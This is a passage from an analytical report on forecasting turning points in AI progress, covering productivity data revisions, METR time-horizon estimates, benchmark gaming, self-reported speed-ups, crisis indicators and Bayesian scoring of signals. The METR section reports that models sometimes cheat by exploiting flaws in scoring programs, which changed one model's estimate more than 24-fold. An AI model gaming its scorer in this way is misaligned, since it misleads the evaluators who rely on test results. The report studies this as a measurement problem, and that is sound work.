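Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, so its effects should appear in programming before they appear in national figures. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only about 30%, and downloads hadn't risen to match.

A release also needs people to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. The formula for partial speed-ups, which also applied to AI research, shows roughly how much this limits the gain. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and releases rise by 30%, the formula implies that coding accounts for about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. Releases may also rise less than coding speed because some of the extra code is of little use, or because developers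 put more into each release.

The ratio of releases to coding activity is a useful indicator. On these figures, it has fallen to 46% of its earlier level. If activity kept rising while the ratio fell, AI would mostly be adding to unfinished work. If the ratio started to recover, companies would probably have found ways to speed up review and testing, and measured output could then rise. Downloads or sales are also worth checking, because companies can release more software without more people using it.

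Large companies show a similar gap between using AI and earning more from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. This is weaker evidence than the software data, because competition can force a company to pass its savings on to customers, so productivity can rise without raising profit. The 37% also includes companies with any size of effect, so it could stay the same while the average effect grew.

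### Nordhaus's tests for a growth explosion

Some economists have asked whether AI could do more than shift productivity growth from one normal rate to another. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus examined how computing could make growth accelerate without limit and which signs would appear beforehand. Using data from before the current AI boom, he concluded that such acceleration wasn't near.

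The argument depends on how easily machines can replace workers. With no change in skills or TFP,

growth of output = s × growth of capital + (1 − s) × growth of hours

If capital grows 6% a year and hours don't grow, output grows 2.8% when s is 0.47 and 4.8% when s is 0.8. Faster output growth then allows more investment in capital, which raises growth further.

Whether capital's share, s, rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies switch between capital and labour. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share rises as companies accumulate machines, and growth can keep accelerating. If it is below 1, some human work remains essential, so adding machines makes workers relatively scarcer and labour's share rises.

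| What the theory predicts | US data | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | 3.0% in 2024, 2.2% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to mid-2026 (business sector) | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Labour's share was a record low of 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 | Yes, but AI may not be the cause |
| Wages grow faster as capital accumulates | Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | No |
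| Computing takes a growing share of spending | OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue equals about 0.5% of US nonfarm output | Growing quickly from a very low level |

Wage growth belongs in the table because, in this model, workers' pay rises even as their share of income falls. Each worker has more and more capital to work with, so an hour of labour becomes more valuable. A falling labour share with slow wage growth would therefore not fit the model.

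Inflation explains much of the recent fall in labour's share. In the year to mid-2026, labour costs per unit of output rose 1.4% in the business sector while the price of that output rose 4.7%, which reduced labour's share by about 3%. If prices had risen 2.4%, as in 2025, and pay had been the same, the share would have fallen by about 1%. Companies can raise prices faster than wages for many reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher energy prices or weaker competition.

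Labour's share has also been a misleading indicator before, falling during the 2000s and early 2010s while productivity growth was slowing. Even if capital's share now rose by one percentage point every year, it would take 33 years to reach 80%.

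## Data conditions that make the signals unreliable

The official estimate of growth in US output per hour for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.8% in May, 0.3% in June and 0.8% again in August. A forecaster who treats weak quarters as a warning could have raised an alarm in June and withdrawn it in August because of revisions alone. Data on chips, construction and AI models have similar problems. Many of these problems bias the figures in a predictable direction, and a forecaster can check for most of them.

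### Revised productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates productivity by dividing an estimate of output by an estimate of hours worked, and both estimates change as more source data arrive. The agency normally publishes its first figure about five weeks after a quarter ends and a second about a month later. Two separate annual updates, one adding a fuller count of hours and the other adding revised national accounts, can each change several years of data at once.

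The table gives growth in nonfarm output per hour, as an annualised rate, with the date in 2026 on which each value first appeared.

| Quarter | First value | Later values |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% (8 January) | 5.2% (5 March) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% (5 March) | 1.8% (24 March), 1.6% (7 May) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% (7 May) | 0.3% (4 June), 0.8% (6 August) |
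| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% (6 August) | 2.1% (5 November) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% (5 November) | Next revision due 8 December |

Revisions to output caused the whole swing in estimated productivity growth for the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of output growth from 1.5% to 1.0% in June and raised it back to 1.5% in August, while its estimate of growth in hours stayed at 0.7%. The bureau's *Second Quarter 2026, Revised* left the second-quarter figure at 1.4% in September, but the annual update of the national accounts then added 0.7 points.

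That update revised output back to 2021, so it also affected the older quarters. Growth of 2.1% over the latest year implies that growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 now averages between 1.2% and 1.5%. The average was 1.2% as of August, so it has either stayed about the same or risen slightly.

We can see what an observer would have concluded at each date by putting growth over the latest year into the simplified regime-switching rule. The rule assumes growth of 3.0% in the high-growth state and 1.3% in the low-growth state, with quarterly noise of 2 percentage points. Each row starts again from a 50% probability of the high-growth state.

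| Release | Growth over the latest year | Probability of high growth | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 1.9% | 40% | One very strong quarter, but no pickup in the trend |
| 5 March | 2.8% | 75% | Growth has probably picked up |
| 24 March | 2.5% | 64% | The case for a pickup is weaker |
| 7 May | 2.9% | 78% | A slow quarter in a strong year |
| 4 June | 2.8% | 75% | Growth has almost stopped for a quarter, but the year is still strong |
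| 6 August | 2.2% | 52% | No evidence either way |
| 5 November | 2.1% | 48% | A strong quarter, but still no evidence of a new trend |

Some of these changes come from new quarters entering the calculation and old ones leaving it, but the fall from 75% to 64% in March was purely a revision. The growth figures for 24 March come from *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*, a blog post by the data company Truflation.

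A revision to hours had an even larger effect. In January, output per hour in the whole business sector appeared to have grown 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, and the growth figure rose to 2.6%. By the same rule, this raises the probability of high growth from 48% to 68%.

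Commentators at the time were more confident than these probabilities justify. In May, The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* said the case for a productivity revival had strengthened, and put trend productivity growth in nonfarm business at 2.5%, the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald said the first-quarter slowdown would probably reverse as companies invested in AI. After first-quarter growth was revised down to 0.3%, the Miami Herald's *US first-quarter worker productivity, labor costs revised lower* still called the underlying trend strong. Two months later, growth over the latest year had dropped to 2.2%, mainly because it no longer included a surge of about 4% in the second quarter of 2025.

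The Productivity Institute also pointed to nonfinancial corporations, whose output per hour had reportedly grown 5.4% in the fourth quarter of 2025. In June the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut that figure to 4.2%. In November it lowered the sector's productivity growth for all of 2025 from 2.9% to 2.1%, while raising that of nonfarm business from 2.1% to 2.3%. A forecaster who picks the fastest-growing sector is more likely to pick one whose figures are too high.

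The pay data that Kahn and Rich's model relies on are no more stable. In March, growth in hourly pay seemed to have risen from 3.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.7% in the fourth. By August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised those figures to 6.2% and 3.7%, which show a slowdown instead.

The quarterly figures in the table were revised by +0.3, −1.2, 0 and +0.7 points from first to latest value, with no consistent direction. The annual growth figure for 2024 has recently been revised up twice, from 2.8% to 3.0% and then 3.2%, but that doesn't mean the next revision will also be upward.

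A forecaster can check a signal by keeping every data vintage (the version available on a given date) and recalculating the signal from each one. Another check is to raise and lower the latest figure by the size of the largest recent revision. If the 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026 were revised by up to 1.2 points in either direction, it would be between 2.4% and 4.8%, and the probability of high growth based on that quarter alone would be between 53% and 76%, so no plausible revision in December would settle whether the trend has changed.

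### Late and missing reports

Construction trackers learn of some projects late, so the newest quarter in their data is usually the least complete and tends to show a false slowdown. BloombergNEF gave this explanation for the 16% fall in construction starts in the third quarter of 2025. If the previous quarter was fully counted, late reporting would explain the whole fall only if 16% of the third quarter's eventual total was still missing.

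The best check is to compare counts made the same length of time after each quarter ended. Suppose a tracker first counted 80 starts for last quarter, then raised this to 100 as late reports came in. Its first count for the new quarter is 84. That is a 16% fall from the revised count but a 5% rise from last quarter's first count. Most trackers overwrite old counts, so forecasters need to save them to make this comparison. If Cleanview's figure of 8.4 GW for the third quarter of 2026 rises in later editions, late reporting caused part of the fall it recorded that quarter.

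Government data can also become unavailable. The US government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics didn't publish productivity for the third quarter until 8 January 2026. It published the figure for the third quarter of 2026 on 5 November, so the shutdown delayed the 2025 figure by about two months. During those months the latest available growth figure was 3.3% for the second quarter of 2025, which the agency revised to 4.1% when it resumed publishing.

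Delays can make a figure seem better confirmed than it is. According to ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised*, the second estimate of third-quarter growth, published on 29 January, was still 4.9%. But it came only three weeks after the first, which left less time for new source data to arrive. The revision to 5.2% followed five weeks later.

The agency normally uses its household survey to estimate the hours of self-employed people, but it didn't carry out the survey for October 2025. A gap like this makes the figures noisier, though it doesn't push them up or down in a predictable way.

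Late publication shortens an indicator's lead, so historical tests should date each signal by when it was published, not by the quarter it describes.

### Tests that have become too easy

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths. This works well when some tasks are much too hard for the model. Once the model completes most of even the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond the data, and small differences in performance produce very large differences in the estimate.

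For example, suppose a model's success rate is known only from 31 tasks that take people about eight hours, and that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. The estimated horizon is then

8 hours × 2<sup>L/0.6</sup>

where L is the log-odds of success on the eight-hour tasks. A success rate of 75% gives 28 hours, 80% gives 40 hours and 85% gives 59 hours. The difference between the lowest and the highest estimate comes from about three tasks out of 31. METR's real method uses all task lengths at once, but it has the same difficulty. In January 2026 it had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present set.

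Scoring choices can matter even more than the shortage of long tasks. A model sometimes cheats, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR published three estimates for one model in 2026: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. A forecaster who compared one model's lowest value with a later model's highest would infer a large acceleration, even if the two models were equally capable.

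On tests without an extrapolated scale, scores can't go above 100%, so progress appears to slow down near that limit even when models keep improving. Extrapolated horizons, by contrast, can be far too high or too low.

Analysts can use METR's horizon for an 80% success rate, which is shorter than the 50% horizon and so stays within the range of task lengths for longer. They can also repeat the trend test under every published scoring rule, using the same rule for all models. If a break appears only when cheating counts as success, the more likely explanation is that newer models cheat more often.

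### Changed questions and corrected methods

The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they use AI. Until late 2025, it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share of companies answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18%.

Under the new wording, the share rose from 18% to 22% over the following eight months, or half a point a month. The jump when the question changed was as large as 16 months of growth at that rate. A forecaster who joined the two series would conclude that adoption had accelerated sharply at the end of 2025. Some of the jump was real growth, but it can't be separated from the effect of the wording without companies that answered both questions.

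The simplest solution is to add a step to the trend line at the known date of the change:

y = a + bt + cs

where s is 0 under the old question and 1 under the new one, so that c absorbs the jump and b is the growth rate. The cost is that a real jump at the same date would disappear into c as well. A change of slope would still be visible, once enough answers to the new question had accumulated.

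Corrections to a data series can produce a false slowdown. In March 2026 METR fixed a problem in its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every four months, it goes through 1.5 doublings in six months. A forecaster who compares an uncorrected value with one from six months later that was corrected down by 20% would miss about a third of a doubling, so the horizon would appear to double only every 5.1 months. Downloading the whole series again after each correction avoids this error, but charts and news articles that copied the old values remain wrong.

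Adding new models and benchmarks to Epoch AI's capabilities index can also change existing scores. Analysts who save the full table on each date can tell a new record score from a re-estimate of an old one.

### Prices mistaken for quantities

Dollar figures rise when companies buy more and when prices go up. In the second quarter of 2026, output in the US nonfarm business sector grew at an annualised rate of 1.7%, while the price of that output rose 7.0%, according to the August release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Measured in dollars, output therefore grew 8.8%. Statisticians remove price changes from national output, but nobody does this systematically for spending on AI.

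Memory chip prices are currently the main concern. If memory makes up a fifth of the cost of an AI server and memory prices double, the server costs 20% more but computes no faster. If equipment prices rose 20% on average, the near-doubling of AI capital expenditure that J.P. Morgan expects in 2027 would buy at most 67% more equipment.

The revenue forecasts of server makers such as Dell have the same weakness. A company that passes on higher memory prices can report record revenue while it ships fewer servers. Profit margins help detect this. Suppose a server sells for $100,000 and costs $90,000 to make. If memory adds $20,000 to the cost and the maker raises the price by the same amount, revenue per server rises by a fifth, profit stays at $10,000 and the margin falls from 10% to 8.3%. Rising revenue with a falling margin suggests that prices explain part of the growth, although stronger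 competition also lowers margins.

Spending can understate growth too. If new chips do twice as much computing per dollar, compute purchases can double while spending stays flat. AI revenue can likewise stagnate during a boom in usage if laboratories keep cutting prices. Physical quantities avoid both errors, so chip shipments in H100-equivalents and data-centre capacity in megawatts are better evidence of a turn than any figure in dollars. Forecasters still need the dollar figures to judge whether companies can pay for what they have ordered.

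### What people believe about their own speed

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

On a task that would take an hour without AI, these programmers needed about 71 minutes with AI but thought they had needed 48. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. One reason may be that waiting for an AI system feels easier than writing code, even when it takes longer.

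METR has since found signs of a real speed-up. In February 2026 it reported on a second round of the experiment, held in late 2025. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers the reduction was only 4%, and the confidence interval again included zero.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI presumably helped a lot on these tasks, so leaving them out lowered the measured benefit. Randomised trials were the best check on self-reports, but they are becoming harder to run because fewer people are willing to work without AI.

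A constant bias in self-reported speed-ups matters less for detecting turning points than for measuring levels. Anthropic's staff doubled their estimate of their own speed-up within months, from about 6× to 12×. If they overestimated by a factor of 1.5 both times, the real speed-up still doubled, from about 4× to 8×. But the bias probably isn't constant. It could grow as people delegate more work and lose track of how long it would have taken them to do it themselves.

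Self-reports can suggest that something has changed, but a forecaster shouldn't use them to measure how much. A company could check them cheaply by timing a random sample of tasks each quarter, including some that staff agree in advance to do without AI. It would need to pay staff enough to accept tasks that would be slow without AI.

### Redaction and measures that companies choose

Outsiders can't repeat a calculation if the company withholds the inputs, as Anthropic did with METR's study. The withheld evidence could strengthen or weaken the case for an acceleration.

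Choosing which measures to publish creates a bias. Suppose a laboratory tracks ten equally noisy indicators of research speed, and none of the underlying values has changed. The highest of the ten readings will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above its true value. If the laboratory publishes only that one, outsiders will see what looks like a clear improvement, even though the laboratory reported the number accurately.

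A company may overstate or understate its growth, depending on whom it wants to persuade. Fast growth impresses investors, but it can also trigger costly safety measures and attract regulators. Anthropic's public wording in August, for example, left out how close its estimate was to the safety threshold. Even revenue figures depend on how a company chooses to present them, as the conflicting reports about OpenAI showed.

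A forecaster can list the measures each company published last year and check which have disappeared. A missing measure is a reason to trust the remaining ones less, though it doesn't show what the value was. A forecaster can also turn a claim outsiders can't check into a prediction about public data. For example, if a laboratory's research is twice as fast, its released models should perform better than their old trend predicts within a year, unless it withholds its best models.

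### Indicators that people act on

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. In 1980, for example, the British government set a target of 7% to 11% a year for growth in a broad measure of the money supply, which had seemed to predict inflation. The money supply grew more than one and a half times as fast as the top of that range, but inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to below 5% in 1983. Banks had earlier avoided a limit on deposits by moving business to where the statistics didn't count it. When the limit ended, much of that business returned, which added to the measured growth.

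AI benchmarks are vulnerable in the same way. Once customers and investors follow a test, laboratories have a reason to train their models on similar problems, and scores rise faster than general ability. To check for this, a forecaster can compare scores on a well-known test with scores on a new or private one that covers the same skills. If only the well-known test shows a break in trend, laboratories have probably aimed their training at it.

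If a safety threshold requires expensive precautions once research speed doubles, a company has a reason to choose whichever reasonable measurement method gives a result just below a doubling. Outsiders then learn less from whether the threshold has been crossed, because values slightly under it become more common whether or not research has sped up.

Financial indicators can also affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose credit default swap spreads above 10% have usually come before cuts in spending. If lenders learn this and refuse new loans once spreads pass 10%, the cuts will follow almost automatically. The indicator will look more accurate, but it will give less warning and may cause downturns that would otherwise not have happened. If companies instead respond to the warning by signing fewer contracts, they may avoid the bust, and the forecaster will record a useful signal as a false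 alarm.

Construction starts have a milder version of the problem, because developers may begin early if they expect a state to pause data centres. Physical evidence is still harder to manipulate than announcements or test scores. Companies can clear land to impress investors, but few would install cooling equipment for chips they don't plan to run.

### Which problems matter most

The ranking below is a judgement about how much error is likely to remain after a forecaster has made the checks described here.

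| Rank | Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | AI-driven productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secrecy about training runs | Test ceilings and scoring choices | Self-reported gains |
| 2 | Late reports of construction | Redaction and selective publication | Revisions |
| 3 | Prices mistaken for quantities | Training aimed at well-known tests | Changed survey questions |
| 4 | Changes in what trackers count | Self-reported research speed | Late official releases |

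Training runs that companies don't disclose rank first because no other data can correct most of the errors they cause. Late reports rank second because they affect the newest quarter, where an early warning would appear. Price changes probably cause the largest errors in raw data on compute, but they rank third because chip counts and megawatts can correct most of those errors.

Scoring choices are the most serious data problem for measuring algorithmic efficiency. One such choice has changed a model's result at least 24-fold, more than most real turning points would. The redaction of laboratories' training compute figures is nearly as serious, because even careful use of public test scores cannot replace them.

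Data revisions are the main problem in judging whether productivity growth has picked up. Revisions to output per hour have mostly been about a percentage point or less, and waiting for the next annual update removes much of that error. AI's share of that growth is more uncertain, because much of the evidence comes from AI users' own estimates of how much it helps. In METR's first trial, participants were wrong even about whether AI helped.

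## Scoring a signal and combining several into a forecast

How much a signal should change a forecast depends on how often it came before past turning points and how often it appeared when no turning point followed. AI has almost no such record, so this section begins with economics, where researchers have tested leading indicators for decades.

### Warnings of currency crises

In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's currency until it loses much of its value or the central bank runs down its foreign reserves, or both. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a warning system that counts a signal as good if a crisis follows within 24 months. Each month then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether there was a signal and whether a crisis followed within that time.

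| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A (hit) | B (false alarm) |
| No signal | C (miss) | D (correct silence) |

The hit rate is A/(A + C) and the false-alarm rate is B/(B + D). Dividing the second by the first gives the noise-to-signal ratio:

[B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)]

A perfect indicator scores 0, while one that scores 1 signals as often in calm periods as before crises and so has no predictive value. The system tests many thresholds for each indicator and keeps the one with the lowest score. The threshold is a percentile of each country's history, so a 5% fall in exports counted as a signal in Thailand but not in Mexico.

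*Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) repeated the exercise for 20 countries and found 70 crises between 1970 and 1995. The best indicator was the real exchange rate, which adjusts for differences in prices. When it was far enough from its trend to give a signal, a crisis followed within 24 months 59% of the time. Up to 27% of all months in the sample fell in the 24 months before a crisis, so the signal roughly doubled the probability of one.

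Edison then expanded the sample to 28 countries and 91 crises. The real exchange rate still had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, but it ranked only 15th by the share of crises it signaled, because it gave many correct signals before some crises and none before many others. Falling exports gave at least one signal before 72% of crises, but with more false alarms than the exchange rate. Exports are therefore the better indicator for someone who can respond to false alarms with little harm; otherwise, the exchange rate is better. Edison concluded that the system was useful for diagnosis but often missed crises or predicted ones that didn't happen.

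### The US Leading Economic Index

The Conference Board combines ten indicators into its Leading Economic Index (LEI), which usually turns about seven months before the US economy does. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) tested the index using only the figures that forecasters had on each date, and found that it performed substantially worse. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim's summary of the result, the index predicted industrial production on revised data but not in real time.

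*Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) found that the index helped predict industrial production in real time, one to six months ahead, between 1989 and 2009. But a hit rate calculated from revised data is probably too high.

The LEI's latest long warning was a false alarm. The Conference Board (2022) said the index had fallen for six months in a row by August 2022, "potentially signaling a recession". The signal lasted until January 2024, when the index fell for the 23rd month in a row (Reuters, 2024). With a lead of seven months, a recession should have begun by early 2023, but none came. The Conference Board later said the signal had ended with the index's rise in November 2024, so the length of the false alarm depends on which release we use.

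According to the Conference Board (2024), its index signals a recession only when it falls steeply over six months while more than half of its ten components weaken. The second condition is meant to stop a few bad figures from causing an alarm. However, four of the components measure manufacturing and another three come from financial markets. Manufacturing is a small part of the US economy, so a slump there can weaken almost half the components without a recession. The ten components therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would.

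### Critical slowing down

Ecologists look for a different warning sign, a rising correlation between successive measurements. A lake or forest close to collapse recovers more slowly from each disturbance, so each measurement is more like the one before it. They call this slower recovery "critical slowing down".

This takes far more data than AI series offer. To detect a rise in the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 at two standard errors, a forecaster would need about 166 observations before the rise and 166 after it. That is 83 years of quarterly data, and Epoch AI's chip data begin in 2022. The theory also describes systems that keep returning to an equilibrium, whereas the quantities in the AI series keep growing.

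### Past warnings of an AI slowdown

Since 2022, several analysts have warned that growth in AI computing would soon slow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued this in a report on training compute. The research firm Omdia forecast slower growth in chip sales, according to UKTIN's *Omdia*. Many observers took Microsoft's pause in construction at some sites as a sign of weak demand, but Construction Owners' *Microsoft Data Center Construction Restarts in North Carolina* (2026) reports that work has resumed. The chip analyst Jim Handy predicted a pause in spending in Electronic Design's *What Happens When Hyperscalers Take Their Foot Off the Accelerator?* (2025).

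| Warning | Signal | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2022 | Training costs, scarce chips, difficulty of running many processors together | Growth in training compute can't last, and a slowdown may have begun | Growth of about 5× a year since 2020, though recent data are thin | Mechanism |
| Omdia, 2024 | Smaller and more efficient models | Chip sales rise from $78 billion in 2024 to $151 billion in 2029, with growth slowing sharply after 2026 | Slowdown not yet due, but sales have probably passed the 2029 figure | Size |
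| Readings of Microsoft's pause, 2025 | Three inactive campuses | Demand for AI data centres is weakening | Work resumed by early 2026 and US construction boomed | Mechanism |
| Handy, December 2025 | Capital spending at 25% of revenue, and one flat quarter | Large cloud companies will pause spending, perhaps in 2026 | Planned spending for 2026 rose 77% | Timing |

CSET reported that the compute used for the largest models grew 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, or about 5.3× a year. Epoch AI's figure for the years since is almost the same. The obstacles CSET listed were real, but investors were willing to pay far more to overcome them than CSET assumed. However, growth in *new* compute did fall, from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5× since, so someone who defined the event loosely could call the report a success.

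Omdia's forecast implies that sales will grow about 14% a year after 2024, although they had grown about 2.8-fold a year over the previous two years. We can't judge the forecast's timing yet, but its growth rate already looks too low. El Balad's *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي تدفع الإنفاق على إنشاء مراكز البيانات بأمريكا* (2026), citing Bloomberg's figures, reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $208.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If only a fifth of that bought AI chips, those four companies alone were buying them at a rate of $167 billion a year.

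Microsoft's pause delayed the three campuses, which will probably open their first capacity around the end of 2027. But it was a mistake to infer the whole industry's plans from one company's. Quarterly construction starts in the US rose from about 5 GW in the second quarter of 2025 to almost 12 GW in the second quarter of 2026, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026).

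Handy admitted that the timing was hard to predict but called the outcome unavoidable. We can't give his prediction a high score because he set no deadline. Credit investors now share his worry that spending has outgrown demand, though, so he may still have been early.

We can't calculate a false-alarm rate for AI warnings from these cases alone, because we would also need the warnings that came true and the calm periods in which nobody warned of anything.

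### From a signal to a probability

The forecaster should first define the event and its deadline precisely enough that two people with the same data would agree on whether it happened. The forecaster then has to fix the indicators and their thresholds before looking at the latest values. Otherwise it's too easy to choose a threshold that the current figure has just crossed.

Each indicator then needs a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. When there are very few past cases, a common correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. An indicator that signaled the only known slowdown gets a hit rate of 2/3, or 67%, instead of 100%. If it gave false alarms in 3 of 16 calm quarters, its false-alarm rate is 4/18, or 22%.

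The last input is the base rate, the probability of the event before we consider any signal. Suppose it is 15%, and that an indicator has a 70% hit rate and a 25% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 periods, a turn would come in 150, and the indicator would catch 105 of them. It would also give about 213 false alarms in the other 850. So only about 33% of its signals (105 of 318) would be right.

Only 33% of the indicator's signals are correct even though it catches 70% of turns, which is a lower share than most people expect. Calm periods are so much more common than turns that even a modest false-alarm rate makes most of the signals false.

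With several signals it is easier to use odds, the probability of the event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Bayes' rule then becomes

new odds = old odds × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The fraction is 0.70/0.25, or 2.8, which is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio. Multiplying odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, by 2.8 gives 0.494, which is again a probability of 33%. A second signal that is equally good and independent of the first multiplies the odds by 2.8 again and raises the probability to 58%.

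The absence of a signal is also evidence. It multiplies the odds by (1 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.4, which lowers the probability from 15% to about 7%.

These results are only as accurate as the hit and false-alarm rates used to calculate them. If the true hit rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90% and the true false-alarm rate from 10% to 40%, the probability after a single signal could be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

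### When several signals are really one

If the second signal always appears whenever the first does, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 33%. Most real signals are somewhere in between. The right multiplier for the second signal is

chance of the second signal, given the first, if a turn is coming / chance of the second signal, given the first, if no turn is coming

If the second signal follows the first in 85% of cases before a real turn and in 60% of cases otherwise, the multiplier is 1.42 and the probability rises from 33% to 41%. The second signal then counts about a third as much as an independent one would.

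Share prices, credit costs and order cuts often reflect the same change in expected AI revenue, so a forecaster who treats them as separate signals counts that change more than once. When investors expect less revenue from AI, they sell shares in AI companies. Lenders have less protection against losses, so they charge more. Companies that can't afford the higher rates cut their orders, and their suppliers' shares fall as well.

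Order cuts add some information, because many credit scares never affect orders. After October 2026, for example, Dell's shares roughly halved while the company raised its revenue forecast. The best second signal is one that could easily have contradicted the first, such as satellite images of building sites.

### The Brier score

Once the deadline passes, the forecaster can score the forecast. The Brier score for one forecast is

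(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and the score for a series of forecasts is the average. Someone who had put the chance of a US recession in 2023 at 90% would have scored 0.81, and someone who had said 40% would have scored 0.16. Diebold (1989), also with Rudebusch, used formal scoring rules of this kind to evaluate recession probabilities from the leading index.

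One fairly good indicator improves the score only a little. With a base rate of 15%, a forecaster who always says 15% will score 0.128 on average. One who says 33% after a signal and 7% when there is no signal will score 0.112, which is 12% better. Scores on single forecasts vary so much that it would take about 180 independent forecasts for this improvement to reach two standard errors.

Nobody can make 180 independent forecasts about the end of 2028. Forecasters can get feedback sooner by adding many short-term questions, such as whether construction starts will exceed 10 GW next quarter. Bad scores on these questions are a reason to doubt that someone can predict turning points, though good scores don't prove that they can.

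### A slowdown in compute growth by the end of 2028

For December 2026, we can define a slowdown as occurring if, by the end of 2028, Epoch AI's estimate of new AI compute over four quarters is twice in a row less than 1.75 times the total for the previous four. The multiple has recently been about 2.5.

The chip data cover just under five years and contain one clear slowdown. That suggests about a 20% chance of a slowdown each year, or 36% over two years. We lower the two-year estimate to 30% because the surge after ChatGPT's release made the observed slowdown unusually likely.

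The probabilities in the table are judgements, and a reader who disagrees can replace them. Each one is conditional on the rows above it.

| Evidence in December 2026 | Chance of seeing it if a slowdown comes | Chance of seeing it if none comes | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices, credit costs and free cash flow have worsened | 70% | 35% | 2.0 |
| Construction starts haven't fallen for two quarters in a row | 68% | 85% | 0.8 |
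| Nine states have a pause on data centres or may get one | 44% | 40% | 1.1 |

Together these multiply the odds by 1.76 and raise the probability from 30% to 43%.

The financial row gets a high false-alarm rate because stress in credit markets often occurs without a bust. The lack of a second quarterly fall in construction is only mildly reassuring, because most slowdowns that begin in 2028 wouldn't be visible in construction starts yet. The pauses matter little for this question, since they would mostly affect capacity that opens in 2029.

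Construction spending looks very strong, but it doesn't get its own row because it pays for work on buildings that developers have already started. Spending could therefore keep rising through the summer while starts fell. *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reports that US spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.19 billion in October. *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October* (Contractor) reports that it had grown by at least 8% in each of five months. The increase in cancelled projects that Johnson reported doesn't get a row either, because those figures have no record of hits and false alarms.

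| Change to the inputs | Probability of a slowdown |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Base rate of 15% | 24% |
| Base rate of 45% | 59% |
| Financial signals ignored | 27% |
| Financial multiplier of 3 | 53% |
| Share prices, credit costs and cash flow counted as three independent signals | 75% |

The last row uses the same evidence as the first but ignores dependence, which turns a forecast of somewhat less than even odds into a confident prediction.

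We can also decide now how to respond to the fourth-quarter figure. If starts fell again, to below 8.4 GW, the multiplier for construction would change from 0.8 to 2.1 (32% divided by 15%), and the probability would rise to 67%. It would rise less if the same loss of credit had caused the fall. October's starts were already 4.6 GW, so November and December together would have to total less than 3.8 GW.

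### Continued acceleration in AI research

For the second question, we need a measure that outsiders can check. We can ask whether the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by at least 21 points during 2027, which is 1.5 times the current trend of 14 points a year. There has been one clear acceleration in the index in about five years, so we start from a probability of 20%.

| Evidence in December 2026 | Chance of seeing it if progress accelerates | Chance of seeing it if it doesn't | Multiplier |
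|---|---|---|---|
| METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Anthropic's staff and internal ratings also point to a speed-up | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| METR's tests of public models show rapid gains in skills that matter for AI research | 78% | 60% | 1.3 |
| The index shows no clear bend since late 2025 | 51% | 85% | 0.6 |
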